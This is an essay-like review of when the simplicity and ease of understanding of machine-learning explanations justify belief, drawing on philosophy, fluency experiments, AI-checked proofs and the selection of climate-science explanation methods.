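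The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Ockham's Razors* (2015), defends simplicity partly on the ground that simpler models often predict new cases better. A model with many adjustable numbers can match accidents in its training data, a fault called overfitting. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to correct for this. Under certain assumptions, the following score estimates how well a model will predict new data:

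score = log-likelihood of the data under the fitted model − number of adjustable numbers

The log-likelihood measures how well a model fits the data used to fit it, and higher is better. Suppose a formula with 3 adjustable numbers has a log-likelihood of −52 and a formula with 9 has −49. The longer formula fits better, but subtracting the number of adjustable numbers from each log-likelihood gives the longer formula a score of −58 and the shorter one −55, so the shorter one should predict new data better.

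Sober does not conclude that simpler theories are always more probable. A straight line is a parabola with zero curvature, so the claim that a relationship follows a straight line can't be more probable than the claim that it follows a parabola. The score supports confidence in a simple model's predictions, not in its truth. Counting adjustable numbers is also a poor guide for large neural networks, which can predict new cases well even with more adjustable numbers than training examples.

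These arguments apply to the simplicity of a model or of a hypothesis about the world, so they apply to a short rule list when the list is the model. They don't apply to a post-hoc explanation, because cutting a SHAP chart from 120 features to 5 doesn't change the model or make it less likely to overfit.

### Ease as a cue to truth

A statement can be easy to process for reasons unrelated to how many causes it mentions, so ease needs a separate justification as a reason to believe it. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews experiments in which ease made people more likely to believe a statement. For example, people more often accepted "Osorno is in Chile" when the letters stood out strongly from the background. They also judged rhyming sayings truer than versions that didn't rhyme. Repeating a statement also made people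 more likely to believe it, even when they didn't remember encountering it before.

Letter contrast has no connection with truth, so it is tempting to dismiss the whole tendency as a bias. Reber and Unkelbach argue that it is often justified, using the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if the mental process behind it is reliable. They set the standard at better than chance and apply Bayes' theorem to ease that comes from repetition:

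P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

The argument covers only statements that a person has met before, and it assumes that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to understand. P(easy | true) and P(easy | false) then cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving P(true | easy) = P(true). If 90 percent of the statements someone has met are true, an easy one has a 90 percent chance of being true. An easy statement is therefore more likely to be true than false only if more than half of the statements a person meets are true.

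But people don't believe every easy statement. In one experiment, 71 students judged about 59 percent of repeated statements to be true. If 90 percent of familiar statements are true and people accept 60 percent of them whether or not they are true, they will judge 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58 percent correctly. They would be right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, if half of the statements were true, and 40 percent of the time if none were.

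Reber and Unkelbach give two main reasons to think that people usually encounter more true statements than false ones. First, a pyramid's height has one true value and countless possible false ones, so people should encounter the true figure more often than any particular false one. Second, speakers normally say what they believe. These are reasonable assumptions about encyclopedias and everyday conversation, but they acknowledge that nobody has directly measured how much of what people encounter is true.

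The cancellation in the formula also shows that ease contributes little evidence of truth. Among statements a person has already encountered, ease doesn't separate the true ones from the false ones. At most, it indicates that the person has encountered the statement, or something like it, before. Whether that makes the statement more likely to be true depends on how honest and accurate other people are.

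A reviewer of the article pointed out that the answer changes if one counts all possible statements. Suppose that only 1 in 1,000 is true, and that a third of the true statements but only 1 in 1,000 of the false ones are easy to understand. Being easy to understand would then be strong evidence, since it would raise the probability that a statement is true from 0.1 percent to about 25 percent, but the statement would still probably be false. Ease of understanding can therefore be a reason to take an explanation more seriously without being enough reason to believe it.

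Later experiments suggest that how easy a statement feels to read depends on what readers already believe. *Truth feels easy* reports five experiments with 712 participants in total. People found statements they knew to be true easier to read than ones they knew to be false. When they didn't know whether a statement was true, its actual truth made no difference to how easy they found it to read.

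An explanation that a mycologist finds easy to understand probably agrees with what she already believes about spores. Those beliefs are mostly right, so the ease is some reason to believe the explanation. But nobody yet knows whether a new finding is true, so the ease of understanding it is little evidence either way. A correct explanation that contradicts her beliefs may even feel harder to follow than a wrong one that agrees with them.

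### Explanations that someone has made easy

The condition that most statements are true is least likely to hold when someone has chosen or written an explanation to be convincing. The table shows why, using an invented case in which half of all explanations are accurate.

| How the explanations came about | Accurate ones that are easy | Inaccurate ones that are easy | Chance that an easy one is accurate |
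|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy tends to make them easier | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| A writer polishes all of them until they are easy | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Inaccurate ones are simpler to polish | 40% | 80% | 33% |

In the second case, being easy to understand is no evidence for an explanation, and in the third it is evidence against it. Explanations of machine-learning results could fall into any of the three. Developers often choose designs that users find clear, and they train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. Researchers can also select for clarity themselves. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed usually ran several explanation methods. If a researcher keeps whichever chart is easiest to read, its clarity no longer indicates whether it is correct, even if nobody intended to persuade them.

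People can learn not to treat ease as a sign of truth. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which every easy statement in a training phase was false and every hard one was true. Participants later judged hard statements more likely to be true. But they knew which training statements were false, whereas a scientist who reads a SHAP chart rarely finds out whether it misled them.

A warning alone may not help either. In another experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, people heard statements from a man and a woman, and the experimenters told them that one of the two always spoke falsely. Later they were still more likely to accept that speaker's statements than statements they had never heard. Warnings may fail partly because people can't easily tell why a statement is easy to process. Schwarz (2023) notes that a statement can seem true even when it was easy to process only because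 of incidental influences.

### The feeling of understanding

An easy explanation also tends to leave readers feeling that they understand. The philosopher J. D. Trout, in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), argues that this feeling is a poor guide to truth because two biases help produce it: overconfidence, which makes people overrate what they know, and hindsight, which makes an outcome seem more predictable once they have learned it. Someone who sees what a model predicted and why at the same time may therefore feel that they would have expected the prediction. In the study by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, one data scientist similarly concluded from a chart that a planted error at age 38 made sense.

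Trout concludes that an explanation is good because it is accurate, and that the feeling of understanding is useful only when it accompanies accuracy. The philosopher Henk de Regt replied in *Making Sense of Understanding* (2004) that scientists also need theories they can work with, and that this intelligibility depends on skill rather than feeling. The two positions are compatible about when to believe an explanation. Being able to work with an explanation is a good reason to use it in planning an experiment, but a wrong explanation can be just as easy to work with.

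C. Thi Nguyen, also a philosopher, is more concerned with what people do after they feel they understand. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), Nguyen argues that people use a sense of clarity as a signal that they have investigated enough. They need such a signal because nobody can investigate everything, but anyone who can make a bad account feel clear can exploit it. Real understanding lets people sort cases, see connections and explain things to others with ease, so a manipulator tries to reproduce that ease. This is easier when the account doesn't have to be accurate, as in the last row of the table.

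Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and the standardized scores that institutions use to measure complicated things, but the effect can occur without anyone intending it. Like those scores, a feature attribution replaces something complicated with a few numbers that are easy to rank and repeat. Nguyen's argument is consistent with the cost-benefit account of overreliance, in which a reassuring explanation can stop people from checking. If Nguyen is right, clear explanations do the most harm where readers would otherwise have kept looking. The studies of trust and reliance covered so far did not measure when participants stopped looking.

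In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett raise a similar worry about scientists who use AI tools. These scientists may believe that they understand a subject more deeply than they do, or that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tools can test. They may also believe that the tools are objective, although the tools' data and design reflect a particular point of view. Messeri and Crockett fear that whole fields could narrow to the questions and methods that suit AI without anyone noticing.

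Their article draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment, so it can't show how common these illusions are among scientists. The closest evidence is from the same study by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists felt confident that they understood the charts but missed most of the problems. This is evidence for the first illusion. The other two concern research fields over many years, so an experiment on individuals can't test them.

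### Fit to the model, prediction and mechanism

Even readers who aren't swayed by an explanation's clarity have to decide what believing it would mean. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, separate three questions that are easy to confuse when a chart is clear: whether the explanation describes the model accurately, whether the model predicts the phenomenon, and whether the model reaches its predictions in the way that the phenomenon produces its outcomes. A scientist who wants to learn how a disease works needs the third to be true, but faithfulness establishes only the first and predictive accuracy only the second.

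Oh and Jin begin with a real case in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on images held back from training but lost about half of their performance at new hospitals. Heatmaps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the images and on the markers that label a patient's left or right side. The researchers confirmed this by swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image, which changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers happened to indicate the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources.

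The heatmaps accurately showed what the model relied on throughout, and a highlighted marker is about as easy to understand as an explanation can be. Readers can spot the problem only because they know that a letter in the corner of an X-ray is not a symptom. If the model had relied on an equally irrelevant patch of lung, the heatmap would have been just as easy to read, but the problem would have been much harder to notice.

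Testing at new hospitals exposed this fault, but Oh and Jin describe one that such testing could not expose. Suppose that technicians everywhere position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that recognizes position will then make the same predictions as one that recognizes disease, in every hospital where anyone can test it. To tell the two models apart, researchers need a sick patient in a healthy patient's position, an image altered to show this, or a ward that positions everyone alike. They will look for such a case only if they already suspect that position matters, and they can't learn that from the model's accuracy or from a faithful explanation of the model.

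The gap remains even if a model's predictions are perfect and it uses no misleading feature. Suppose a builder adds one stone to a pile on the first day, two on the second and so on. After 100 days the pile has 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 100 = 5,050 stones. One model adds the daily numbers one by one, and another calculates 100 × 101 / 2. Both are always right, and each can have a faithful explanation. The second explanation is shorter and quicker to use, but only the first describes how the pile was built. A scientist with only the second model could not tell from its predictions that the pile was built differently.

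Oh and Jin consider the reply that researchers could build known causes into a model, so that a faithful explanation of the model would also describe the world. They accept that this can work. But the researchers would have put that structure in themselves, and the model could still carry out each step differently from how it happens in nature.

Oh and Jin conclude that an explanation of an accurate model can suggest how a phenomenon might work, but that other evidence is needed to establish how it does. Even a suggestion deserves attention only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems or can be tested. This reasoning is sound, but its usefulness in practice depends on how much outside evidence a scientist has, and Oh and Jin don't say how much would be enough. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction,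 defining an explanation in this field as an account of how a model works rather than how the world works.

How easy an explanation is to understand depends on the explanation and its reader, so researchers can't tell from ease alone whether the explanation is right about the model or the phenomenon. The model and the phenomenon could both change while a chart explaining them stayed just as easy to read.

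### When a simplified explanation is good enough

One might object that scientists use many simplifications they don't believe literally. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature by assuming that molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. Both assumptions are false, yet the law predicts the behavior of most gases well at ordinary pressures. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations.

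In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher defends post-hoc explanations by comparing them to idealized scientific models. Critics say such explanations merely rationalize a model's output, because they often rely on a second, simpler model that works quite differently from the first. Fleisher answers that idealized models also misrepresent what they describe and still help people understand it. An explanation can leave out most of what a network computes and still show which patterns in its behavior matter.

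Emily Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone doesn't disqualify an explanation, but wants a test of whether the distortion is harmless. Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024) sets out a framework for separating successful idealizations from deceptive explanations, and finds that leading feature-attribution and counterfactual methods currently fall short of it. The idealization defense therefore shows that a simplified explanation can be good, but doesn't establish whether a particular method's explanations are good.

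The defense seems to hold for the gas law because what the law leaves out makes little difference to the pressure in a bicycle tire, and engineers know that the law fails when a gas is close to turning liquid. An explanation of a model should meet the same two conditions: what it leaves out should make little difference to the question being asked, and its users should know when it fails. Saying that a mushroom model relied on odor is a fair simplification if someone wants to know what mattered most for one specimen, but not if they want to know how the model will classify a species with no smell, because that depends on the features left out. Winikoff's contrastive explanations met the first condition by design, while the one-feature reasons in the music experiment did not.

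Claims about the world also need evidence connecting the model to its subject. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that a lack of this evidence, rather than the model's complexity, is often the main obstacle to learning from a complex model. Doctors already know a good deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to skin cancer, so a model that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding. Without such knowledge, a simpler explanation of the model wouldn't help. In both Fleisher's and Sullivan's accounts, people have reason to believe a simplification because of what they know about its limits and its subject. Being easy to understand is a benefit of simplifying, but it doesn't add to that evidence.

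### Proofs that people accept before they understand them

The clearest example of people having an excellent reason to believe something they don't yet understand comes from mathematics in 2026. In 1957, Warren Hirsch suggested that, on a many-sided shape with n faces in d dimensions, one can always get from any corner to any other by following at most n − d edges. A cube, for example, has 6 faces in 3 dimensions, and 3 edges are enough. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, and mathematicians turned to a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows any limit that grows no faster than a fixed power of n and d.

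On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) gives its length as 57 pages. The disproof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof.

The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted the result within days without looking at the proof, citing its Lean certificate in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* Intuition would have helped little, since most researchers in the field had been unwilling to bet either way, and the smallest shape that the proof constructs has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, too many for anyone to picture.

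Huiberts could also use the result without following the proof, because this required only the statement of the theorem. The conjecture matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimization problems by moving from corner to corner. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that the method runs in polynomial time if one first shifts the constraints slightly. The disproof means that the traditional version can't always run in polynomial time, so Huiberts concluded that these shifts provably speed the method up.

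Kalai, who ran an open online collaboration on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010, welcomed its disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). He accepted the result while the work of understanding it was still ahead. He described an exchange of emails among experts, one of whom was planning an online seminar to study the new results.

Even with a Lean certificate, people still need to understand what the program has checked. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, explains that someone has to confirm that the proof adds no extra assumptions and that the formal statement means the same as the claim in ordinary language. In OpenAI's October release of mathematical results, for example, the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that had such code did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the blog Xena that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted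 on Mastodon. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One paper presents a claimed proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only one of the paper's corollaries.

Checking proofs in Lean is valuable where it applies. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three papers in the October release were retracted because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code. When a theorem has been checked, only its statement has to be readable, however difficult the proof is.

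Shortness can be a reason to believe a claim when it makes the claim easy to check. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a counterexample that fits in a single social media post. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a mapping built from polynomials stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, it must be reversible. The counterexample has a constant factor of −2 and sends several points to the same place. Other mathematicians could confirm both facts by calculation, and the counterexample's brevity helped them do so. The calculation justified belief, since a short formula with an error would have been just as easy to read.

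Many mathematicians want to understand a result, not just have good reason to believe it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, who hold that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. They describe how mathematicians traditionally absorb a new proof through talks, discussion and repeated simplification until a student can learn it from a textbook. In this process, mathematicians make a result easier to understand because they already think it is true and important.

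In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, which formal checking protects. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, too much for any one person to absorb fully, and mathematicians may likewise have to work together to interpret AI proofs.

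The reactions to the October proofs show what understanding a proof adds to knowing that it is correct. Roman Sauer writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he recognized one of his own techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. He could not have learned from a certificate that the technique applied so widely. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them, unless people are content to leave that work to AI as well.

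Researchers can check whether a model predicts well by testing it on new data, and whether an explanation is faithful to the model by changing an input. But no program can confirm that a model works as a disease does, in the way that Lean can confirm a proof. Afroogh and colleagues recommend that experts verify a model's predictions instead of relying on post-hoc explanations. Verification would justify relying on the predictions, much as Huiberts relied on the theorem, but anyone who wants to know the mechanism still has to test it in the world. An explanation that is easy to understand can help by making clear what to test.

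## How much should simplicity count when a scientist chooses an explanation method?

Scientists need explanations they can use, though an explanation that is easy to understand isn't necessarily right. A complete account of a neural network is little help in planning an experiment if nobody has time to read it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science*, report that geoscientists are often unsure which explanation method suits their question, because the jargon is unfamiliar and the number of methods is growing fast. One response is to score each method on simplicity and several other properties, then pick the one with the best scores.

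### A guide for climate scientists

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, illustrate this with a task from earlier research by Labe and Barnes. A neural network takes a map of average temperatures around the world for one year and predicts the decade. The maps, each with 13,680 pixels, come from 40 runs of a climate simulation that covers 1920 to 2080. They trained one network that treats the map as a long list of numbers and another that detects patterns among neighboring pixels. The first predicted the right decade for 67 percent of the test maps, and the second for 71 percent.

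Scientists already know the date of each map, so they care less about the prediction than about which regions the network used to make it. Those regions may be where the effect of climate change is clearest. Labe and Barnes had identified the North Atlantic as one of them, because part of it cools while most of the world warms.

For the year 2068, Bommer and colleagues compared DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, with LRP-z, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction backward through the network and divides it among the pixels. Both methods color a pixel red if it counted toward the predicted decade and blue if it counted against it. The two maps shared some features in Australia and around Antarctica, but their colors were reversed in parts of the North Atlantic. A scientist using one method could conclude that temperatures there helped the network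 recognize the decade, while a scientist using the other could conclude that they pointed to a different decade.

Bommer and colleagues scored ten methods on five properties. Raw scores for different properties have different scales, so they converted each one to a skill score, which weather forecasters use to compare a forecast with a simple baseline. Here the baseline is an explanation made of random numbers:

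skill = (method's score − random score) / (perfect score − random score)

If an explanation made of random numbers has a Gini index of 0.33 and a method's explanation has 0.60, the method's skill is (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.40. A method that does no better than random gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1.

The methods fall into two groups. Contribution methods, such as LRP, DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients, estimate how much each pixel raised or lowered the prediction. Sensitivity methods, such as SmoothGrad, estimate how much the prediction would change if a pixel changed. The table shows the results for the network that treats the map as a list.

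| Property | Test | Skill scores |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Add slight noise to the map and see how much the explanation changes | Similar for all methods, 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Faithfulness | Replace the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the prediction changes | Best for contribution methods, up to about 0.6 |
| Randomization | Scramble the network's weights and see whether the explanation changes | Best for sensitivity methods, 0.58 to 0.99 across all methods |
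| Complexity | Calculate how concentrated the explanation is | Best for contribution methods on the Gini index, up to 0.47; low for all methods on entropy |
| Localization | Count how many of the highest-scoring pixels are in the North Atlantic | Low for all methods, 0.33 at most |

Contribution methods were generally more faithful and more concise, so a scientist doesn't always have to choose between the two. The clearest exception was LRP-composite, a version of LRP meant to be easier to interpret. On the pattern-finding network, its explanations were more concise and more robust than those of related methods, but less faithful.

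Sensitivity methods may have scored poorly on faithfulness partly because the test is based on contributions, which these methods aren't designed to measure. For the first network, Bommer and colleagues chose LRP-z, which was among the most faithful methods. They suggested adding SmoothGrad, because it responds better to changes in the network's weights.

### What a conciseness score leaves out

Bommer and colleagues include conciseness because they assume that concise explanations "facilitate researcher interpretation". They did not test this, since no researchers read the explanations. Even if the assumption is right, a more basic objection to rewarding conciseness is that some models use many features.

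Suppose a model adds up ten inputs that all matter equally. A faithful explanation gives them equal scores, so its Gini index is 0, the worst possible for simplicity. An explanation that names only one input scores 0.9, the best possible for ten inputs, although it leaves out 90 percent of what the model uses. The formula uses only the explanation, so an explanation that is short because the model is simple can get the same score as one that is short because it omits most of the model.

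This could easily happen with the temperature maps. Every method's explanations had an entropy close to that of random numbers, which Bommer and colleagues attribute to the natural variability of climate data. But warming affects most of the globe, so the network may use evidence from most of the map, in which case a faithful explanation should be spread out.

Contribution methods may also look concise for the wrong reason. They multiply by each pixel's value, which here is the difference from that place's average temperature. A near-average temperature therefore gets a score near zero, however sensitive the network is to that pixel. Bommer and colleagues note that this can lose information. A region that hasn't warmed could be a useful clue to the decade, yet these methods would leave it almost blank.

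An explanation can be both concise and robust without revealing anything about the network. One that always named the same single pixel would be perfectly concise, and perfectly robust because it would never change, but it would do badly on the faithfulness and randomization tests. LRP-composite did better on conciseness and robustness but worse on faithfulness, so its two good scores are weak evidence that it is the better method.

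The most concise method in a published comparison may not be the most concise for a scientist's own model. Bommer and colleagues found that the methods' faithfulness and randomization scores followed a similar pattern for both networks, but that their conciseness, robustness and localization scores depended on the network.

### Choosing the weights

A scientist choosing a single method has to decide how much each property counts. Suppose method A is more faithful and method B is more concise. The last two columns show their total scores under different weights.

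| Method | Faithfulness | Conciseness | Equal weights | 0.8 for faithfulness, 0.2 for conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

Method B ranks higher with equal weights, and Method A ranks higher when faithfulness gets more than two-thirds of the weight. A scientist can't tell from the scores which weights are right.

The result also depends on the formula for conciseness. If a stricter formula gave A 0.05 and B 0.15, A would score higher even with equal weights, 0.425 to 0.325. This is realistic, because the climate explanations scored much lower on entropy than on the Gini index. Equal weights therefore mean little unless a gain of 0.1 is worth the same on both scales.

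*A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) presents a tool for making these choices more systematically. It starts with 113 post-hoc methods that have available code and filters them by criteria such as the type of data and model. Users then supply scores for the remaining methods and set the weights by rating each criterion from 1 to 10, comparing the criteria in pairs, or using a formula called CRITIC to calculate the weights from the scores. The tool ranks the methods in ten different ways and combines the rankings by giving points for each position.

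The tool can only be as good as the criteria people enter. In one example, 70 people aged 18 to 22 rated explanations of a model that detects hateful images. The criteria were understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness, informativeness and satisfaction, and none of them measured faithfulness. LIME came first in all ten rankings. Trustworthiness got nearly half of the weight, and the stated reason was that users need to know that an explanation isn't misleading. But the trustworthiness score came from asking people whether the explanation gave them more confidence in the model, and a misleading explanation can do that too.

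Using a formula to set the weights doesn't avoid the problem. One such formula, CRITIC, gives more weight to criteria on which the methods differ and which don't overlap with other criteria. If all the methods tie on a criterion, its weight is zero, as happened with several criteria in an example about diabetes. So if every method were equally unfaithful, faithfulness wouldn't affect the ranking, and one method would still be ranked first.

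The tool also usefully tests whether changing the weights changes which method ranks first, but the results need careful reading. In a loan example with 23 criteria, SHAP ranked first with the original weights. When the researchers varied the weights and recalculated the rankings 200 times, LIME came first in 81.5 percent of the results and SHAP in 15 percent. They concluded that LIME was the more robust choice.

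However, their test of different weights mostly shows that LIME ranks first when all the criteria count about equally, while SHAP ranks first with the weights calculated by CRITIC. They added the same amount, between −0.4 and 0.4, to all 23 weights and then rescaled them to add up to 1. The original weights averaged only 0.043, and 18 of the 20 amounts were larger than that in absolute value. Changes that large make the weights nearly equal. Adding 0.4, for example, put every weight between 0.042 and 0.050.

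A scientist can also combine explanations instead of choosing one. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) does this by giving more weight to explanations that score well on faithfulness, stability and complexity. Combining them may reduce the influence of one method's errors, but it can also hide a disagreement the scientist should know about. If one method shows the North Atlantic counting toward a decade and another shows it counting against, an average could suggest that the region hardly mattered, which neither method showed.

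Any weighted total lets a high score on one property make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable for speed and cost, but conciseness can't make up for describing the model wrongly. A scientist can prevent that trade-off by setting a minimum faithfulness score. A minimum of 0.7, for example, rules out method B, however concise it is. The scientist can then use simplicity to choose among the remaining methods. In their example, Bommer and colleagues similarly wanted concise explanations only "without sacrificing faithfulness".

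### Models that people can read directly

A scientist can avoid much of this problem by using a model that doesn't need a separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. A post-hoc explanation can't match an opaque model completely, because if it did, it would be the same model. Rudin also argued that interpretable models often predict about as well as opaque ones when the features are meaningful, as they are in many medical records.

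Huang and colleagues, however, write that interpretable models such as linear regression and decision trees typically perform worse than opaque ones. They think deep neural networks may be better at uncovering unknown processes in the Earth system. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, write that a model's design doesn't guarantee that people can interpret it correctly. For example, some networks calculate "attention" weights for each part of the input. These weights looked like a built-in explanation until researchers criticized them as unfaithful.

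Scientists can compare the accuracy of an interpretable model and an opaque one by training both on their own data. In the income data that Kaur, Nori and colleagues used, a generalized additive model (GAM) was about as accurate as the opaque model that SHAP explained. When the difference is that small, the interpretable model is usually the better choice, because scientists can simplify it without misdescribing a separate model. A large difference may mean that the interpretable model misses the pattern the scientist wants to study. Whichever model the scientist chooses, it may not work the way the phenomenon does.

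Interpretable models can still be hard to read. In *COGAM* (2020), Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues developed a way to adjust a GAM to a chosen level of cognitive load. Their software smooths some of the GAM's curves, replaces others with straight lines and removes the least useful features. It draws the straight-line features as bars in a single chart, so the reader has fewer graphs to study.

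To estimate how much effort each part takes, the researchers timed 305 people as they each studied and memorized one of 27 versions. If their formula uses natural logarithms, it implies that a typical curve increased reading time by about 14 percent, a straight line on its own graph by 7 percent and a bar by 5 percent. Replacing curves with bars should therefore save time. The evidence for smoothing curves is weaker. The researchers assumed that each extra turn in a curve adds effort, but among displays with the same number of curves, those with more turns took less time to read.

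Simplifying the model didn't always make it less accurate. Abdul and colleagues tried their software on four datasets, two on house prices, one on concrete and one on wine. On two of the four, it found models that were about as accurate as the full GAM but no harder to read than a sparse linear model, which has only bars. On the concrete data, more accurate models generally took more effort to read. On one set of house prices, the linear model was slightly more accurate than the full GAM. How much accuracy a scientist gives up for simplicity therefore depends on the data. These tests compared only interpretable models, so they don't measure how much accuracy opaque models would add.

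In the main experiment, 1,858 online workers took a chart-reading test and 398 passed. Those who passed each studied one of three models that predict house prices in Boston: a linear model, a full GAM, or an adjusted GAM that the researchers chose because they expected it to be accurate and take little effort to understand. Participants then tried to reproduce parts of the display from memory. Finally, with the display in front of them again, they calculated how much changing one feature would raise or lower the price.

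People read the adjusted model about as quickly as the linear one and remembered it about as well. The full GAM took longer to read and was harder to remember. But people answered the questions about price changes most accurately with the full GAM, less accurately with the adjusted model, and least accurately with the linear model. Some participants complained that they had to do the arithmetic themselves with the bars, whereas they could read the answer off a curve.

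The display that was quickest to read was therefore not the most useful for every question. A scientist who wants to remember which features matter may do best with bars, while one planning how much to change a feature in an experiment may need the curves. Participants rated the three displays about equally demanding, so their ratings did not reflect the difference in reading time. The paper contradicts itself about which display people found easiest to understand. The experiment did not measure trust or reliance, and the participants were members of the public who had passed a demanding test.

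### Showing detail in steps

A scientist can also keep the full explanation but show only part of it at first. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends starting with the main points and letting readers open further detail. This might help because, in the paper's interviews and observations, some users read only the first sentence of a long text, and an expert complained about explanation tools that present 30 plots at once.

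The evidence that showing detail in steps reduces effort is weak. The project page for the training-data experiment described earlier, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, suggests that it does. But according to the abstract of the published paper on the same experiment, Anik and Bunt's *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (2026), steps did not effectively reduce cognitive load, though participants felt that they learned more. The abstract also reports that detailed explanations increased cognitive load, but also increased trust, sense of fairness and feeling of understanding. Participants preferred them to summaries, the reverse of what the project page reports.

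Going by the published paper's abstract, which is the better source, the study doesn't support the idea that presenting an explanation in steps makes its detail easy to understand. The study also concerned a model's training data rather than its predictions. Steps may still be worth using because they leave the full explanation available, but readers may not find it easier to understand.

### When a simplified model fails on new data

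An explanation that is faithful on familiar data can be misleading on new data. Bommer and colleagues checked explanations on maps from the same simulation they used to train the networks, but scientists often want to know what a model will do in conditions absent from its training data.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified versions of a network still match the original on unfamiliar data. They trained small Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to close brackets in the right order. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")". Researchers often reduce a network's internal calculations to a few dimensions so they can plot and inspect them. Friedman and colleagues ran these reduced versions as models and compared their predictions with the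 original network's.

On bracket arrangements that the network had seen in training, a simplified version with only four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Anyone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated what the network could do.

A different simplification had the opposite fault of doing slightly better than the network when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, though it matched the network on new arrangements. In a test on computer code, simplifying one part of a larger network had an especially strong effect when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. The simplified and original versions agreed on 75 percent of these predictions in the programming language used for training, and on as few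 as 61 percent in other languages.

Later work suggests one reason simplification can mislead. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard feature. With only the two strongest components of its internal activity, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better. A simplified version may therefore leave out something the network needs just as much as what it represents most strongly.

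These experiments used small networks and no human readers. They also simplified the network's internal calculations rather than a list of feature scores, so they don't show how often a short SHAP chart would mislead a scientist. But they show that a simplification needs testing on the kind of data the scientist wants to draw conclusions about. For example, a climate scientist could check an explanation of simulated maps against maps of observed temperatures.

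### A procedure for choosing

The evidence favors considering simplicity late, after rejecting methods that aren't faithful or stable enough. A scientist can test faithfulness by changing the inputs that an explanation marks as important and checking that the prediction changes, and test stability by making tiny changes to the input and checking that the explanation stays much the same. Scrambling the model's weights also helps, because an explanation that stays the same afterward can't depend much on what the model learned.

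No single test of faithfulness is enough. In the climate study, sensitivity methods did better than random on one faithfulness test and worse than random on the other. Bommer and colleagues also warn that the results depend strongly on the values that replace the original pixels. Seth and Sankarapu point out that researchers can make a method look better by adjusting such settings. Scientists can guard against this by choosing the tests, settings and minimum scores before they see the results. The right minimum depends on how serious a mistake would be, so choosing it always takes some judgment.

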